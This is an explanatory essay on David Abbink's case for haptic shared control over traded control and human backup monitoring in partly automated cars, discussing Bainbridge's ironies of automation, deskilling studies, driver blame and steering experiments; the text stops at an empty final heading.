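# David Abbink's argument for shared control in the human oversight of AI

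## What Abbink proposes and what he means by shared control

David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, studies how people and partly automated machines can carry out a task together. Most of his examples are cars. A car that can steer and brake by itself on only some roads still needs a person, who usually watches while the car drives and takes over when it fails. Abbink argues that this is the wrong job for somebody who remains responsible for the outcome. He thinks that as long as the driver has to answer for a crash, driver and automation should act continuously and at the same time, and each should be able to influence the other. He calls this shared control. If a manufacturer takes responsibility while the automation is on, Abbink would let the automation drive alone and hand control back later.

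### Where the position comes from

Abbink's doctoral thesis dealt with a gas pedal that helps a driver follow another car through haptic assistance, which is help that a person feels as a force. According to a biography from HospitalityInside, the thesis contributed to Distance Control Assist, a system that Nissan put on sale in Japan and the United States in 2008. The Delft Haptics Lab, which Abbink leads, then extended the work to steering wheels and remote-controlled robots. His TU Delft staff page lists projects with Nissan from 2002 to 2015 and with Boeing from 2007 to 2011.

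He also directs two wider ventures, AiTech and FRAIM. Four TU Delft faculties launched AiTech in September 2019 to study meaningful human control, which requires that people can really influence an automated system and properly answer for what it does. FRAIM, a centre for research on physical work, dates back to spring 2021, according to TU Delft's *Who we are*. Its projects cover work such as nursing at the Erasmus MC hospital and baggage handling at Schiphol Airport.

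Abbink was already arguing for shared control in 2014, in *Haptic Shared Control*, the slides of a guest lecture. There he asked why a person should be kept at all if the machine's guidance is always correct. His answer drew on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator, and on Donald Norman, who called in 1990 for machines that give continual feedback. Abbink conceded at the end that haptic shared control lies between manual control and automation, "inheriting benefits but also limitations of each".

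Four years later Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, tried to settle what "shared control" means. They acknowledged that trading control can be better when the person has enough time to get back into the task, and that there was no solid evidence yet for their hopes about shared control.

His public statements from 2019 on are firmer. Abbink gave his inaugural lecture in March of that year, and TU Delft's *Inaugural address David Abbink* (2019) records his argument that robot symbiosis, by which he means people and robots learning from and supporting each other, deserves more attention than robot autonomy. According to the Newswise announcement of the lecture, people make poor backup systems for autonomous robots because watching a machine is tedious and they start doing other things, especially when nobody has trained or paid them to watch.

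In a later interview with TU Delft, Abbink compared the usual arrangement to a "hot potato" that person and machine throw back and forth. He described a television presenter who was driving a car with driver support down a narrow back road. When she moved right, over the white line, to make room for an oncoming vehicle, the car beeped and steered left just as the other vehicle came past, and then the emergency brake threw the cameraman forward. With shared control, Abbink said, she would have felt some resistance in the wheel, but no sudden jolt and nothing strong enough to stop her.

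Abbink makes his argument most fully in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). The article grew out of ten years of classroom debates at Delft and keeps their roles: Abbink argues for shared control, his colleague Joost de Winter argues against it, and Petermeijer takes a more moderate view. Abbink says that traded control "should be avoided" in driving and that drivers should share control "as long as drivers are held responsible when automation fails". This is a stronger position than any in the 2018 paper, though the format may explain some of the difference, since the three deliberately narrowed the topic to get a sharp debate.

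### Supervising, trading and sharing

Abbink's vocabulary comes from research on remote-controlled machines. In 1967 the engineers Ferrell and Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and monitors a robot as it reaches them by itself. Writing about undersea robots in 1978, Sheridan and Verplank added a distinction between sharing and trading control, which Abbink relies on. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

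Supervising and trading control usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. A driver who switches on automated lane-keeping and later takes back the wheel has traded control twice and supervised the automation in between. When Abbink criticizes traded control, he is mostly criticizing the supervision between trades.

"Shared control" had come to mean several things. Sheridan also used it for a person who supervises some variables and directly controls others. In that sense, a driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed is sharing control. In Abbink's usage, the same driver is steering manually and trading control of the speed, because the driver and the machine never act on the same thing at the same time. A single car can therefore combine several arrangements, one for each control.

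### The 2018 definition

Abbink and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. In shared control, people and robots interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a dynamic task that each could do alone under ideal circumstances. "Robot" here means any designed system with some intelligence and autonomy that acts physically on its surroundings, such as a car with lane-keeping.

"Congruently" mostly means at the same time, so somebody who leaves the task to the machine and comes back later isn't sharing control, even if the two never disagree. Under the paper's first design rule, each side should also perceive directly how the other is changing its intended action, before the vehicle's movement reveals it. When two people carry a table, for example, each feels the other start to turn before the table moves.

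A perception-action cycle is the loop in which someone senses a situation, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. Both parties have to take part in the whole loop. A device that beeps when the car drifts helps only with the sensing, and the driver still has to decide what to do and turn the wheel. "Dynamic" is used in its usual control engineering sense, meaning that the situation keeps changing during the task, so the action needs constant correction. Keeping a car in its lane is the standard example.

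Because each side must be able to do the task alone, shared control requires a machine that can already do the job when conditions are good. Abbink isn't asking for less capable automation, and in the 2022 debate he says that sharing and trading are two ways of connecting a driver to exactly the same system. The requirement also rules out machines that do what no person could, such as some military aircraft that are so unstable that only a computer can keep them in the air. Pilot and computer are both active all the time, but they aren't doing the same task.

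| Arrangement | Why it is not shared control |
| --- | --- |
| Manual control | There is no automation |
| Full automation | There is no person |
| Traded control | Person and machine act at different times |
| Warnings and decision support | The machine informs; only the person acts |
| Stabilisation beyond human ability | The person could not do that task alone |

Two parts of this are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Abbink and his co-authors count exoskeletons, robotic prostheses and intelligent wheelchairs as shared control, although many people use these because they can't do the task unaided, so the examples fit only if "under ideal circumstances" is read broadly. The difference between shared control and decision support is also small. In the paper, people and machines can share a plan or a decision as well as a movement. One example is a wheelchair that takes commands from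 brain signals. User and chair both contribute to the decision to turn at the next suitable place, and the chair has to signal its choice early enough for the user to overrule it. On the most natural reading, this differs from advice because the chair's contribution enters the joint decision directly, while advice has no effect until somebody acts on it.

Abbink uses the exclusion about human ability to rule out automatic emergency braking, which engages only in the last moments before a crash. De Winter complains that this excludes a success of traded control by definition.

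### Cruise control and the gas pedal

Abbink's most frequent example is following another car. With adaptive cruise control, the driver chooses a following distance with a button and can take their foot off the pedal. A sensor measures the gap, and the system accelerates or brakes to maintain it. This works until the system reaches one of its limits. Bad weather degrades the tracking, a sharp bend or a roundabout can make the sensor lose the car ahead, and the system can brake only so hard. If it detects a limit approaching, it warns the driver, who then has to find the pedal and work out what is going on.

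The haptic gas pedal from Abbink's lab uses the same sensor data and turns it into a force on the driver's foot. When the car ahead slows down and the gap shrinks, the pedal pushes back harder. The driver can let the foot rise with it, which slows the car, or press on through the resistance, perhaps because the car ahead is about to turn off. Foot and motor together set the pedal's position, which controls the engine as in any other car. If the sensor loses the car ahead in a bend, the extra force should disappear, and the driver's foot is already on the pedal. But de Winter points out that the forces are sometimes too weak to feel, so the driver may not notice the change.

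Abbink and colleagues describe one comparison of the haptic pedal with cruise control on real roads, in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. This traffic suited the cruise control badly, because the system disengaged at low speed and drivers had to brake themselves whenever the situation required a deceleration above 2.5 metres per second squared. They preferred the haptic pedal both to the cruise control and to driving without help, mainly because switching the cruise control off and on again annoyed them. De Winter and colleagues note that newer systems can follow traffic down to a full stop, which removes much of the reason for this preference.

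### Which loop?

Both of these drivers are "in the loop" in the loose sense, which covers any human part in an automated process, from continuous steering to approving a finished output. In the narrower sense used in control engineering, the loop is the perception-action cycle, and a driver who supervises cruise control is outside it until something goes wrong.

Abbink wants to keep humans in the loop, but he objects to giving them a role in which they only monitor. On his account, the main purpose of haptic shared control is to keep drivers in the loop so that they can catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits, and better driving in ordinary conditions is secondary. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" too broadly, applying it whenever the automation is imperfect and the human is vital, although many of those systems trade control.

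A similar worry appears in the literature on meaningful human control, which began with debates about autonomous weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) recalls an early argument that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. But the question in this literature is whether a person has enough influence and understanding to bear responsibility. Shared control is one way to give a person influence, and somebody could accept that people need enough influence and understanding but still prefer another design.

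### His statements on AI, and since 2022

Asked how society can keep control over AI and robots, Abbink told TU Delft that he examines only a small part of the problem. He hopes that good interaction between one person and one robot creates the conditions for machines to stay under control, but he called that hope scientifically unsatisfactory and gave this as his reason for joining AiTech. He comes closest to connecting his own work with the control of AI in *Kunstmatige Intelligentie* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a set of undated Dutch lecture slides. He writes there that autonomy isn't the end goal of robots or AI and that cooperation is what counts, and he cites his work on haptic shared control on the same slide. He gives a general direction but doesn't say what shared control would be for a system without a steering wheel.

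Since 2022 Abbink's subject has changed more than his view. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), an interview about meaningful human control, he says that people can be responsible only if they have a practical and realistic ability to intervene, and he applies this to recruitment software as well as cars. He doesn't mention shared control. The 2024 introduction says, as de Winter might, that human control "should not be overrated", and adds that more independent AI can improve safety. Abbink is one of its six authors, and the passage favours a balance that depends on context, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. But it counts against reading him as saying that more human involvement is always better.

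Most of his recent work concerns robots in the workplace. In TU Delft's *robots revolution on the shop floor*, he recalls helping to build a lifting robot for healthcare workers, who didn't use it because they found it too big and heavy. He now wants development to start from the workers' own experience. When he won the Stevin Prize, a major Dutch science award, he said that he dislikes "overblown expectations around robotics" (TU Delft, *David Abbink receives Stevin Prize*, 2024). In 2026 he took part in a public session on living alongside robots, organised by Dramaturgy for Devices (2026), and co-wrote Tabone, Lusi and colleagues (2026), in *Third International Workshop on Worker-Robot Relations*. He has not withdrawn the case for shared control in driving in any of these statements, but the 2022 debate appears to be the last place where he argues it at length.

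## Why Abbink rejects the human as backup monitor

Abbink's objection to the backup monitor, the person who watches automation and steps in when it fails, is partly about ability and partly about fairness. Put together, his side of the 2022 debate and his 2023 interview with TU Delft give roughly this argument:

1. In an open environment such as a public road, automation will sometimes fail unexpectedly.
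2. Manufacturers still expect a person to step in when that happens.
3. Monitoring leaves this person less able to step in.
4. It is unfair to hold people responsible for an outcome that they had no realistic chance to prevent.
5. Designers should therefore change how person and automation interact, so that nobody has to serve as a backup monitor.

The numbering is a reconstruction, since Abbink makes these points in running text.

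### Failures and the duty to catch them

To support his claim that automation will keep failing, Abbink cites almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology that carmakers reported in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022. The figure is weak evidence as he presents it, because he doesn't give the distance driven or say how many of the crashes the automation caused. His argument from the history of aviation is better. It is much easier to show that automation can work than to show that it works always and everywhere. An aircraft took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, but airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit.

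De Winter calls this picture a caricature and points to companies such as Waymo that deploy cars without a steering wheel. The example does little to weaken Abbink's argument, because he is talking about cars whose driver remains responsible, and a car without a steering wheel has no driver to blame. As George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) note in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a paper that Abbink co-wrote, most driving automation on sale still works at Level 2 of the industry's scale. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to supervise it constantly and stays responsible.

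### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that monitoring is a bad job for a person is much older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

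Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner, and that a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who suddenly has to take over an automated process doesn't have that time.

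Checking the automation is no easier. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person could, the operator can't check them as they are made. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

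The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to cars, because a road isn't a display on which nothing happens. Bainbridge's remedies also differ from Abbink's. She suggested some hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, which De Winter could quote in defence of automatic emergency braking. Abbink draws on her diagnosis that automation leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

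### Six pitfalls and their cause

De Winter compiled the list of six pitfalls that opens the 2022 debate. Abbink accepts all of them.

| Pitfall | What happens | Example in the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of situation and mode awareness | The person loses track of the surroundings, or of what the automation is doing | Drivers can't tell which assistance functions are active |
| Deskilling | Manual skill fades without practice | Airline pilots get little time at the controls |
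| Unbalanced workload | Long stretches with little to do end in sudden overload | A minor fault sets off dozens of alarms |
| Behavioural adaptation | People change their behaviour and use up part of the safety gain | Ships sailed faster once they had radar |
| Misuse | People trust the automation too much | A driver ignored alerts to hold the wheel before a fatal crash |
| Disuse | People reject automation that would help them | Drivers switch off a system that annoys them |

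De Winter and Abbink disagree about what causes the pitfalls and how to fix them. De Winter expects manufacturers to engineer them away as they collect data on incidents, as the aviation industry does. Abbink writes that the pitfalls are "not the result of automation itself" but of the decision to trade control.

Some of the paper's own examples show that this claim is too strong. Radar doesn't steer a ship, so a captain who sails faster with it hasn't traded control with anything. As an example of misuse, De Winter cites a review of 158 errors that people made while driving with satellite navigation, 28% of which involved a death, but a navigation device only gives directions. Abbink also concedes that behavioural adaptation still occurs with shared control. A narrower claim is easier to defend, namely that traded control makes lost awareness and sudden overload worse, because it takes people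 out of the task and may put them back without warning. These two pitfalls also matter most for the ability to step in, whereas disuse is wasteful but doesn't make anyone a worse monitor.

The evidence that drivers monitor badly is fairly good, though not uniform. In a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, which De Winter describes, drivers braked later when the automation had been completely reliable than when it worked half the time or when they drove manually. They may have assumed the car would handle the situation. But De Winter also describes experiments where automation improved drivers' awareness of the road, which can happen when they have a reason to stay attentive.

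Newer crash figures fit Abbink's view. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers press reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distraction was a factor in 28.7% of the crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Speeding and tiredness were also more common in the automated cars, so the two groups may have had different kinds of drivers. Reporters may also look harder for distraction when a car has driver assistance.

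### Does monitoring erode skill?

Deskilling has the weakest support of the six in the 2022 paper. The clearest data come from a laboratory experiment that Ammons and colleagues published in 1958, which didn't involve automation. Three hundred participants practised keeping a model plane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances moved it, half of them for one hour and half for eight. They returned between one day and two years later. Those who returned after one or two years performed worse than at the end of their practice but recovered in about 15 minutes.

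Whether that is reassuring depends on how much time the person has. A pilot who can fly by hand for fifteen minutes before anything difficult happens has lost very little, but a driver with two seconds to react does not benefit from a quick recovery. The task was also continuous, like steering, and De Winter notes that people forget step-by-step procedures more easily.

De Winter calls the experimental evidence on automation itself "scarce" and describes the rest as correlational. In a 2016 simulator study, short-haul pilots had better manual skills than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups also flew different aircraft. A proper test is hard to arrange because researchers would have to follow people for a long time and persuade some of them to change how much automation they use.

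Studies of AI tools have since provided more direct data, much of it from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics began using software that marks possible growths. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods may explain the drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies of this kind can't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

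A prospective trial in Norway didn't find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with detection software, over 5,013 examinations. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Among experienced doctors, the corresponding rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial doesn't rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to what Budzyń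 and colleagues reported.

There is even some evidence of a benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with such software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

However, these doctors weren't backup monitors. An endoscopist with detection software still steers the instrument and searches the image, while the software marks suspicious spots. In Abbink's terms, this is decision support. If the decline that Budzyń and colleagues saw was real, it affected people who had stayed active in the task, which counts against the hope that staying active protects skill. De Winter also questions whether shared control protects skill, because research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding somebody's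 movements doesn't help them learn and may get in the way. He calls it "entirely speculative" to say that shared control would cause less deskilling than traded control.

Studies of programmers are mostly about whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new code library with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and didn't save a significant amount of time. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, the AI group averaged 0.89 on the coding task, compared with 0.69 for the others. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

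Results from other tasks are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but the people who asked may have been weaker to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who requested solutions instead of hints. It also covers a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which participants who had had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, with the largest gains among those who used it to explain concepts.

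So people who hand over the whole task tend to end up worse off than people who keep thinking about it. That fits Abbink's general view, although participants mostly chose for themselves how to use the AI, which weakens the comparison. It also fits Bainbridge's worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which their successors would never get the chance to acquire.

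Abbink's argument doesn't depend on deskilling, though, because a driver whose skills are intact can still lose track of the road within a minute.

### Pilots and drivers

Abbink argues that drivers can't be expected to supervise automation as safely as airline pilots do. Airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and have them work in pairs. Pilots follow strict procedures and checklists, get help from air traffic control, and usually have much more time to respond. Drivers are mostly amateurs, and road traffic is less orderly than air traffic. Even in aviation, he adds, the pitfalls of supervising automation remain a concern. In 2017 the US aviation regulator asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow.

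De Winter replies that airlines automate flying because they have to and because it saves fuel, and that driving is an excellent candidate for automation because it kills so many people. That is a good reason to automate driving, but it doesn't show that an untrained driver can supervise the automation. Petermeijer more usefully points out that drivers make many mistakes when they get little warning and few when they get plenty. If that is right, Abbink's objection to monitoring is weaker wherever a car can reliably warn the driver early, but remains strong in places such as city streets, where nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have.

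### Responsibility without control

Abbink uses two nearly opposite ideas about responsibility, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone. Abbink and colleagues define a responsibility gap as a situation in which it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility for a harm to any person. AI can cause such gaps because it may act faster than anybody can responsibly intervene, because even its designers may not fully understand it, and because so many organisations are involved in building and using it. In a moral crumple zone, a term Madeleine Elish introduced, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

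In the 2023 interview, Abbink says that engineers automate what they can, and the end user "has to sort it out" when the system can't cope. TU Delft introduces the interview with the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida on 1 March 2019. Banner had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot ten seconds before a truck with a trailer turned onto the road ahead of him, and the car went under the trailer at full speed. The case shows how little time a driver may have to react, but it is weaker evidence of the effects of monitoring. Ten seconds is too short for boredom or deskilling to set in, and Banner might not have stopped in time without Autopilot either.

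Abbink argues that people's responsibility must be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. He concludes that nobody can hold drivers responsible for an accident if they didn't have enough time to take back control from the autopilot.

One objection is that people can be to blame for their own inability. A drunk driver reacts too slowly but chose to drink, and a driver who reads the news while the car steers seems similar. The principle should therefore excuse people only for inability they didn't knowingly cause. Abbink's strongest cases are drivers who were paying attention but had too little time, and drivers whose minds wandered unintentionally.

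In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert, Abbink and colleagues tested whether the public draws such distinctions. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car drives itself successfully for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over at once. The driver fails and the car crashes. In one story the driver had been paying attention. In the other four the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, either because they chose to use the car's entertainment system or because their mind wandered. Participants rated on 100-point scales how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were.

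Participants blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer. In the statistical model, the car's blame score was about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver, and they didn't shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. Many explained that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have expected it to fail.

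The stories were hypothetical, and 201 of the 250 people recruited rarely or never drove a partially automated car. In the published wording, attention lapses for "a few seconds" in both the long and the short daydreaming stories, so that comparison is weak unless this is a misprint. More importantly, the study shows whom people blame but can't show that they are wrong to do so. That judgement comes from the principle about ability. In the interview, Abbink says that people blame the driver even when they know that this isn't reasonable. If he means this study, he slightly overstates its findings. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to act, but many evidently thought the blame was reasonable.

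### Would shared control settle who is responsible?

Unfair blame alone doesn't justify shared control, because there are other remedies. Manufacturers could accept liability, and Beckers and colleagues mention British recommendations that users of automated vehicles shouldn't face sanctions when something goes wrong. Companies could also train drivers better or improve the automation. Beckers and colleagues name shared control only as one example of a better design. Abbink himself allows for manufacturer liability, so his argument applies only while the driver remains responsible.

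In that situation, shared control could make the driver's responsibility fairer, provided that it leaves the driver better able to correct the car. But it could also make it harder to tell whether the driver or the automation caused an outcome. A log can in principle show which of them was steering at a given moment under traded control, but under shared control the angle of the wheel depends on both. A driver who went along with a push from the wheel may have agreed with it, failed to notice it or resisted too late. This objection is inferred from how the two designs work, but there is some evidence that drivers find their role ambiguous.

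George and colleagues had 24 people overtake traffic in a driving simulator, with haptic shared control in some trials and traded control in others. In each of these trials the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Drivers felt highly responsible in both conditions, and the difference wasn't significant. The experimenters had told them that they needed to intervene, which seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. George and colleagues find this worrying, because people may accept responsibility even when the system's limitations stop them from fulfilling it.

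One participant wrote that they felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves, and that it was unclear who was responsible when they could intervene but the car could also have finished the manoeuvre alone. Another wrote that they felt less responsible with traded control because their hands were off the wheel. These are single comments, and the experiment measured only whether drivers felt responsible, not whether anyone else could work out afterwards who had caused a crash.

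Outsiders may not try very hard to find out whether the driver or the machine caused a crash. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) asked how people divide blame when one driver, human or machine, is in charge and the other can override. People blame the human more than the machine when both fail to prevent the crash, according to Beckers and colleagues' summary of the research. Shared control keeps the driver's hands on the wheel the whole time, which could make it even easier to blame them for a push in the wrong direction. To protect the driver, a manufacturer would at least have to record the forces that the driver and the machine each apply to the wheel, and investigators would need a rule for what counts as a reasonable chance for the driver to resist.

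## How shared control works and what the experiments show

In haptic shared control of steering, a motor acts on the same steering wheel the driver is holding. The automation uses its sensors to calculate a target angle for the wheel, compares it with the actual angle, and applies a torque (a turning force) towards the target. The driver feels this torque and can yield by relaxing their arms, or resist by stiffening them and steering the other way. The wheel settles where the driver's torque and the motor's torque balance. Its angle sets the angle of the front wheels, as in any other car, and the automation then recalculates. Whether the driver has a reasonable chance to resist depends on how strong the motor's torque is and how soon they feel it.

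In a simplified example with illustrative numbers, the automation steers towards a wheel angle of 10 degrees to the right, to bring the car back to the middle of its lane. The driver tries to hold the wheel straight, at 0 degrees, to keep clear of a cyclist. Each acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards its own angle. The automation has a stiffness of 0.1 newton metres per degree, and the driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.3. The wheel settles at 2.5 degrees, where the automation's torque of 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75 newton metres balances the driver's torque of 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The car turns slightly to the right, and the driver feels a torque of 0.75 newton metres in their hands.

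If the driver relaxes until their arms are only as stiff as the automation, the wheel moves to 5 degrees, and if they let go, it moves to 10. If the automation suddenly fails, its torque disappears and the wheel returns to 0, where the driver was already holding it. This last case matters most to Abbink. (A real wheel also has friction, inertia and a tendency to centre itself, which the example ignores.)

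A formula for one of the Delft lab's designs appears in Gibo (2016), in *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems*, a tutorial that Abbink helped to teach:

T = K₁·E + K₂·|E|·(x − x*)

T is the torque, E is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, x is the angle of the wheel and x* is the target angle. The designers tuned the constants K₁ and K₂ by trial and error. The first term pushes the car back towards the centre. The second is the spring from the example, except that it gets stiffer as the car drifts further from the centre. When the car is exactly in the centre, both terms are zero and the driver feels nothing, which is one reason De Winter worries that drivers won't always know whether the system is on.

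Abbink also wants the automation to learn from corrections. If the driver in the example resists at every cyclist, the system might lower its target from 10 degrees to 4. The wheel would then settle at 1 degree, and the driver would feel only 0.3 newton metres of torque. But the system would need a way to tell deliberate corrections from mistakes, or it would also learn the driver's bad habits.

### Input mixing

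Driver and automation can also share control without both turning the same steering wheel. In input mixing, each commands a steering angle and a computer averages the two. This requires a car whose steering wheel isn't mechanically connected to the front wheels. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write the result as u = λ·uₐ + (1 − λ)·u_d, where uₐ is the automation's command, u_d is the driver's command and λ is the automation's share, between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.25, the commands from the earlier example give 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.5 degrees, the same as before.

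However, the steering wheel now stays at 0 degrees. Unless the designers add artificial feedback, the driver feels nothing and notices the automation only when the car turns. Gripping harder doesn't give the driver more control, because the computer sets λ. Marcano and colleagues write that the automation has final authority in such a system, whereas in haptic shared control the driver has it if they apply enough force.

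Abbink and colleagues count input mixing as shared control but prefer haptic shared control for driving, since a driver may need to overrule the automation. They describe a better use for input mixing in heart surgery, where a robot moves its instruments with the heartbeat so the surgeon can work on a still image of the heart.

### Three axioms

The 2018 paper by Abbink and colleagues contains three "axioms" for designing and testing shared control. In shortened form:

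1. Person and machine should combine their efforts so that each directly perceives how the other is changing its intended action.
2. Shared control does most for safety where conditions can quickly go beyond the automation's design boundary (the limit of the conditions for which it was built) and the person has to adapt fast. It does most for performance where the person's abilities are the main limit and the machine complements them.
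3. Researchers should test systems both within and beyond their design boundaries, as far as people may realistically use them there.

The second axiom is a hypothesis about when shared control works. The third is partly self-criticism. The paper admits that researchers, including its own authors, had followed a "rather self-confirming approach" by testing shared control on the tasks they had designed it for. Since Abbink recommends shared control mainly for when automation reaches its limits, such tests provide little evidence for or against his main claim.

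### The experiments in its favour

Abbink's first piece of evidence is an experiment by Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in which drivers with haptic guidance strayed less from their lane than drivers without it. They also did better than the guidance system did on its own, and Abbink concludes that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But the guidance forces were small, so it isn't surprising that the system steered poorly without a driver. Abbink's comparison also doesn't include traded control. Gibo uses the experiment as an example of testing within the design scope.

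Mulder and Abbink went further in 2011 by testing guidance that sometimes malfunctioned. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for drivers, reports that when drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact, 15.2% of encounters ended in a collision with shared control and 21.2% with manual steering. This result is more useful, but the comparison is again with manual driving.

The best evidence for Abbink's argument is an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), which both sides of the debate discuss. The automation failed silently just before a curve, which is the kind of failure Abbink has in mind. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all of those who had been supervising the automation drove off it. De Winter doesn't dispute the result but asks how often a sensor will fail completely, without warning, at the worst possible moment. This is a reasonable question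 about how many crashes shared control would prevent, but it doesn't affect the narrower conclusion that drivers who are already steering recover better from a sudden failure.

The Minneapolis-area comparison of the haptic gas pedal with cruise control did include traded control, but it is less informative because it shows only which system drivers preferred.

### De Winter's rebuttal

De Winter thinks that shared control gives drivers very little in ordinary conditions and keeps the human errors that automation could remove. He and his colleagues cite a simulator experiment on a narrow road, in which drivers were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 centimetres without it. In another experiment, on a wider road, two kinds of guidance reduced the average distance from 23 centimetres to 14 and 16. De Winter calls these gains modest too, although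 a reduction of at least 30% is substantial. His better point is that automation already stays in a lane more accurately than people do, so a driver would be unnecessary if accuracy were the goal.

The narrow-road experiment also found that drivers went faster with guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which could easily cancel out the benefit of slightly better steering. Abbink, who co-authored the study, accepts that drivers adapt in this way but thinks designers can deal with it. The experiment partly supports him, because drivers didn't speed up when the guidance faded above a set speed. De Winter would rather have a system that makes speeding impossible.

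He also objects that the driver and the automation will sometimes have conflicting goals. If the automation starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, they push against each other through the wheel. Better predictions of what the driver wants would reduce these conflicts but couldn't eliminate them. Labrujere, Petermeijer and colleagues, from Abbink's own group, acknowledge in *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback* (2020) that such differences can annoy drivers or make them stop using the system. They tried projecting the automation's intended path onto the road scene. In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen reports research by the Australasian car safety programme ANCAP that links a poor experience with lane support to high forces that the driver has to overcome.

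De Winter also suggests that guidance may erode skill more than traded control does, because drivers would keep switching between ordinary steering and a wheel with changing forces. He cites no driving experiment for this.

### A thousand emergencies

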